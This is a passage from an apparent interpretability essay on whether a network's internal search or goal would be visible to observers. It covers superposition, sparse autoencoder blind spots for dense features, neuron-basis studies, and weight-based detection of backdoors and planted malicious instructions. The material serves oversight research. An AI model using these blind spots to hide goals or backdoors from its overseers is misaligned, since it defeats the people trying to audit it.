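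They also tested whether the slow features keep track of a malicious instruction hidden in a document, which is a little like a goal that someone else has planted. Gemma 2 2B read records of another model's work, some of which contained such instructions. Hundreds of tokens after the instruction, a probe on the slow features still detected it better than a probe on the fast features did. Pushing the activations along the slow directions also changed Gemma's answer when the researchers asked whether there had been an attack. The model has enough dimensions to keep 164 directions separate from everything else, but these results don't show whether it does.

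Some of these methods could miss a goal that never changes. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one group of features to stay similar from one token to the next. It also trains them to differ between texts, because they could otherwise meet the first requirement by being constant. This second requirement discourages features that are the same in every text.

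## Would a search in its own dimensions be visible?

Dedicated dimensions protect a search from interference, but an observer still has to find them, and some of the usual tools work poorly on features that are always active.

### Finding a direction that no neuron marks

In the residual stream, a goal with a dedicated dimension would still be spread over many coordinates, which an observer could mistake for superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes many researchers and grantmakers for treating superposition as the same thing as neurons that respond to several features. Shi and colleagues avoid this confusion by defining superposition by how much feature directions overlap and how well a decoder can read them, without referring to neurons.

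A dedicated dimension does make a goal easier to find in one way. Suppose the goal varies independently of all other features, with variance σ², along a direction w of length 1. The covariance matrix C records how the coordinates of the activations vary together. Every other feature's direction is at right angles to w, so those features contribute nothing to C along w, and

Cw = σ²w.

This makes w one of the principal components of the activations, so principal component analysis would find the goal's direction even if all the other features were in superposition.

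Principal component analysis of a 10,000-dimensional stream gives 10,000 components, and the observer would have to work out which one represents the goal. Correlated features are a bigger problem. If the goal and the score of the best plan each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the method finds their sum and their difference instead of the two features. So it could separate the block of dimensions that a search uses from the rest of the network and still mix the features inside that block. A constant goal has no variance, so its dimension would look unused.

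Elhage and colleagues also point out that, without superposition, an observer who has identified one feature can remove its direction and look for the next one in what remains. When directions overlap, removing one also removes parts of the others.

### Why sparse autoencoders can hide a dense feature

Most searches for unknown features use sparse autoencoders. A common kind minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

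where x is the activation vector, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, fᵢ is the strength of latent i, and λ sets the penalty for activity.

Suppose a feature has its own dimension, its own latent and strength s. The best value for the latent is f = s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. This doesn't depend on the feature's density, because representing a feature that is active twice as often adds twice the penalty but also removes twice the error. The penalty alone therefore doesn't make the autoencoder drop a feature for being dense.

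However, the autoencoder's bias can hide a dense feature, because using the bias adds no penalty. If a goal's strength ranges only from 0.8 to 1, the bias can supply the first 0.8. That leaves at most 0.2 for a latent to represent, and a penalty coefficient λ of 0.4 or more reduces the latent's activation to zero.

Dense features also tend to merge with others. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which "red" and "triangle" often occur together, so the autoencoder can use one latent for "red triangle" instead of two. When both features have strength 1 and are at right angles, two latents add a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent halfway between them reconstructs the activations equally well with strength √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ. Dedicated dimensions don't prevent this merging, since the features in the example already have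 them.

A search that is always active occurs together with everything else the network represents. Suppose a network aims either left or right, stores this as +1 or −1 along a dedicated dimension, and is always in one of 100 situations. A dictionary with 102 latents could describe this faithfully, with two latents for the goal and one for each situation. But a dictionary with 200 latents could have one for every combination, such as "situation 7 while aiming left", and incur the lower penalty on every input. An observer would see 200 latents that are each active about 0.5% of the time, and none for the goal alone.

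According to the theory in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), such mixing depends on how often features are active together, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each active on 80% of inputs are both active on 64% of them. Earlier work had attributed the mixing to correlation. The theory also predicts that small dictionaries can split features, whereas earlier work had linked splitting mainly to large ones.

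It is unclear how often this happens to a search's features in a language model, but autoencoders can fail badly even on synthetic data. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) tested them on data made from 256 known features, and no run recovered all of them. In one setting, autoencoders trained with the best of five penalties closely matched an average of 23 features (cosine similarity of at least 0.90).

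The main runs reconstructed the data almost as well as possible, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. Their latents were also active about ten times as often as the true features, so a dense latent can be an artifact. Sun and colleagues' tests suggest, though, that many dense latents in Gemma are real. None of the latents in the experiment met the test for a merged pair of features, so merging of the "red triangle" kind doesn't explain these failures. The experiment didn't single out dense features, so it shows a general weakness of the method.

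Ordinary tests may not reveal such failures. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

A goal with its own dimension should at least not look weaker because of interference from other features, though an autoencoder could still merge it with the features that accompany it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds in a theoretical model that autoencoders underestimate features that share dimensions, and that the error grows with the number of features that interfere. In one example, a feature with a true strength of 1.0 shrinks so much that another, at 0.5, looks like the strongest.

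### Which features get their own neurons

Finding a search would be easier if its features lined up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues studied when this happens by adding a ReLU to the middle layer of their toy network, which gave that layer a privileged basis. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, some neurons began to represent several, while others could still represent only one.

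In a harder test, a network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. An exact absolute value takes two neurons, one for ReLU(x) and one for ReLU(−x), so the network could handle only 20 features without sharing neurons between them. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, which made the 21st about 1% as important as the first. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to serve only those features, while other neurons each served a mix of many features.

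Sharing a neuron didn't always affect both features equally. In one pattern, a neuron received one feature with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −½, and its output weights for them were ½ and 2. When the first feature had the value 1, the neuron added 4 to the output for the second. When the second had the value −1, the neuron added only ¼ to the output for the first. Another neuron suppressed the larger error. A network could use the same arrangement to protect an important search feature on a shared neuron.

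Many mixed neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. An observer could identify the main feature from the neuron's strongest activations but not from its weaker ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) similarly links concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation instead of to whole neurons. In GPT-2, the paper compared the 30% of neurons that responded most strongly to each of two classes of film reviews. The two groups of neurons overlapped by more than 60%, about twice as much as randomly chosen groups would.

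If a search is important enough, it might therefore be the only feature on its neurons, or at least the main one. But every feature in these toy networks had the same density, so the results don't show what happens when an always-active search competes with rare features.

### What a transparency constraint would do

Developers could try to make features line up with neurons through a transparency constraint, a restriction on architecture or training meant to make a network readable. Anthropic researchers designed an activation function called SoLU for this purpose. It raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about from 35% to 60%, without making the models perform worse. But it may have made some of the other features harder to find.

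Elhage and colleagues also trained their toy networks to withstand worst-case disturbances, which do more damage when features overlap. This reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the disturbances were 80% as large as the input.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why Anthropic gave up on preventing mixed neurons through sparse architectures. They had trained models with increasingly sparse activations, up to models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That eliminated superposition, because a network can't represent anything as a combination of neurons if only one is active, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

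Their explanation uses a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four features, A to D. One feature is present at a time, each is equally common, and each requires a different next token. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 a quarter of the time, but otherwise has to split the probability among three tokens, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always has to split the probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The loss is therefore lower when the neuron responds to a mix of features, even though nothing is in superposition.

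We can extend this example to a dense search feature. The loss is lowest when the neuron fires as close to half the time as possible, because its signal then carries the most information. A neuron that fires for only one rare feature doesn't fire often enough, so making it fire for more features lowers the loss. Suppose A is a search feature present on half of all inputs, and B, C and D are each present on a sixth. Firing for A alone gives a loss of 0.55, and firing for A and B gives 0.61, so the search feature gets its own neuron.

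With three equally common competitors, this happens whenever the search feature is present on more than 40% of inputs but not all of them, since a feature that is always present gives the model nothing to distinguish. The exact threshold wouldn't carry over to a real network, where a search runs at the same time as other features. But the example shows that mixed neurons are mainly a problem for rare features under this constraint.

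Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't eliminate all mixed neurons from language models trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for these models. A network trained with squared error may do equally well with mixed or unmixed neurons, or better with unmixed ones.

The effect of a limit on active neurons would depend on how the network stores its search. If the search is in superposition, the network could no longer spread its features over many neurons, so it would have to drop some features or put several on the same neuron. The plans would then no longer overlap as directions, but an observer would still find neurons with several meanings.

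If the search already has dedicated directions, the network could in principle rotate them onto neurons without losing anything, though a feature that can be positive or negative would need two ReLU neurons. But if only 50 neurons can be active on each token, a search with 20 always-active features leaves 30 for everything else. Training would then favor combining the search with whatever else is active, as in the "situation 7 while aiming left" example, or moving constant parts of it into the weights. The limit on active neurons could therefore make a dense search harder to read.

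A goal that is already in the weights doesn't activate any neurons, so the limit would not affect it. Limiting the number of nonzero weights might help more, since an observer would have fewer places to check.

### Mixing by accident

Even a network with more neurons than it needs can end up with some that represent more than one feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that random starting weights can assign two features to the same neuron, and that training can then strengthen the overlap. Regularization, which penalizes large values during training, and noise in the neurons' activity can each cause this.

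Suppose each of 1,000 features starts on a random neuron in a layer of 10,000, and 50 of the features belong to a search. On average, about five pairs of a search feature and an outside feature (50 × 950 / 10,000) would start on the same neuron, even though the layer has ten neurons for every feature.

Features that are rarely active together interfere little, so training does little to separate them. Accidental mixing is therefore more likely for plans a network rarely evaluates than for a goal it uses constantly. An observer also can't infer from a mixed neuron that the network ran out of space.

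### The return to neurons in 2026

Several studies in 2026 found that the neurons inside language models' MLPs are easier to interpret than most researchers had thought.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the neurons that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose between singular and plural verbs. They replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages and checked whether the model still made the same choice. They also did the reverse, replacing only the selected neurons. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

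When the researchers used the coordinates of the MLPs' output instead of the neurons, they needed about 100 times as many units. The same information was therefore much easier to isolate before the model wrote it to the residual stream. The researchers attribute this to the privileged basis inside the MLPs, which the output doesn't have. Sparse autoencoders did not give smaller sets of units than the neurons did once the researchers had improved their method for ranking units.

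Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. It estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron that looks like a mixture has often branched into related topics during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

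The essay also reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret. In a version with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Designers had made those improvements to help deep layers learn, so a network can become easier to interpret without a constraint that forces its activations to be sparse.

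*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only a few of its many MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Most of a neuron's influence came from its top and bottom 3% of activations.

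A dense search feature may not fit this pattern. If a neuron represents the score of the best plan on every token, its ordinary values matter as well as its extremes. A description based on its strongest activations might then capture what excellent plans have in common but omit that the neuron represents the score on every token.

Even a small share of a large model's neurons can be a lot of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token if their loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. An observer looking for a search would therefore have many neurons to check, even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

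*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, but it adds "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

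None of these measurements comes from a test of planning. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for a silent intermediate step, working out which state a city is in before naming that state's capital. This is similar to the intermediate results of a search, but the model had no alternatives to compare. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret what neurons add, and the lens may have no word for a plan's score.

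A network could have readable neurons and still use superposition in its residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects well-trained transformers to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not among their MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression more, and that using superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, a network could run a search with readable neurons and store the results along overlapping directions between layers. An observer could then follow the parts of the search that run in MLPs, but might still miss the parts done by attention heads, which seem to work with plans in the chess network.

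### Looking for a goal in the weights

An observer has to examine the weights to find a goal stored only there. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original models. The fine-tuned models had hidden behaviors, such as a backdoor that makes a model act differently when a trigger appears. The comparison helped an auditor find these behaviors, and Shone and Dunlap built methods that find them from the weights.

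This is the closest any of these studies comes to reading a goal from weights, but a hidden behavior doesn't have to involve a goal or a search. The method also needs an earlier version of the model without the behavior. If a mesa-objective developed gradually during the original training, there might be no clean earlier version, although developers could compare copies saved at different stages.

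Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed ROTATE, a method that needs neither a second model nor any inputs. It starts from the observation that neurons with a coherent meaning tend to be linked strongly to a few words and weakly to the rest. The method rotates a neuron's weights to find directions with this pattern, which can separate several concepts within one neuron. It could help reveal a goal that corresponds to a word, such as "red". But a constant goal might exist only as a row of weights that scores plans, and those weights might not favor any particular words.

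### Dedicated or shared, readable or unreadable

The table counts a plan or goal as readable if researchers have identified it in a network's activations and changed the network's behavior by editing it. A goal stored only in the weights doesn't fit in the table, because it has neither a dedicated nor a shared dimension.

Better tools can also change which cell a plan belongs in. Anthropic has published an improved version of the J-lens that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, so some plans that are unreadable today may become readable without any change to the network. Examples of unreadable storage are missing partly because researchers can't show that their tools missed a plan until they have identified it some other way.

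| | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| **Dedicated** | The Sokoban network's path channels come closest, but nobody has measured all of their overlaps. | No confirmed example. Some unexplained dense directions in Gemma 2 2B could qualify, but nobody has shown that they have their own dimensions or belong to a search. |
| **Shared** | Planned rhymes in Claude, which the J-lens reads along overlapping directions. | No confirmed example. If Claude compares possible rhymes before choosing one, nobody has found where it stores their scores. |
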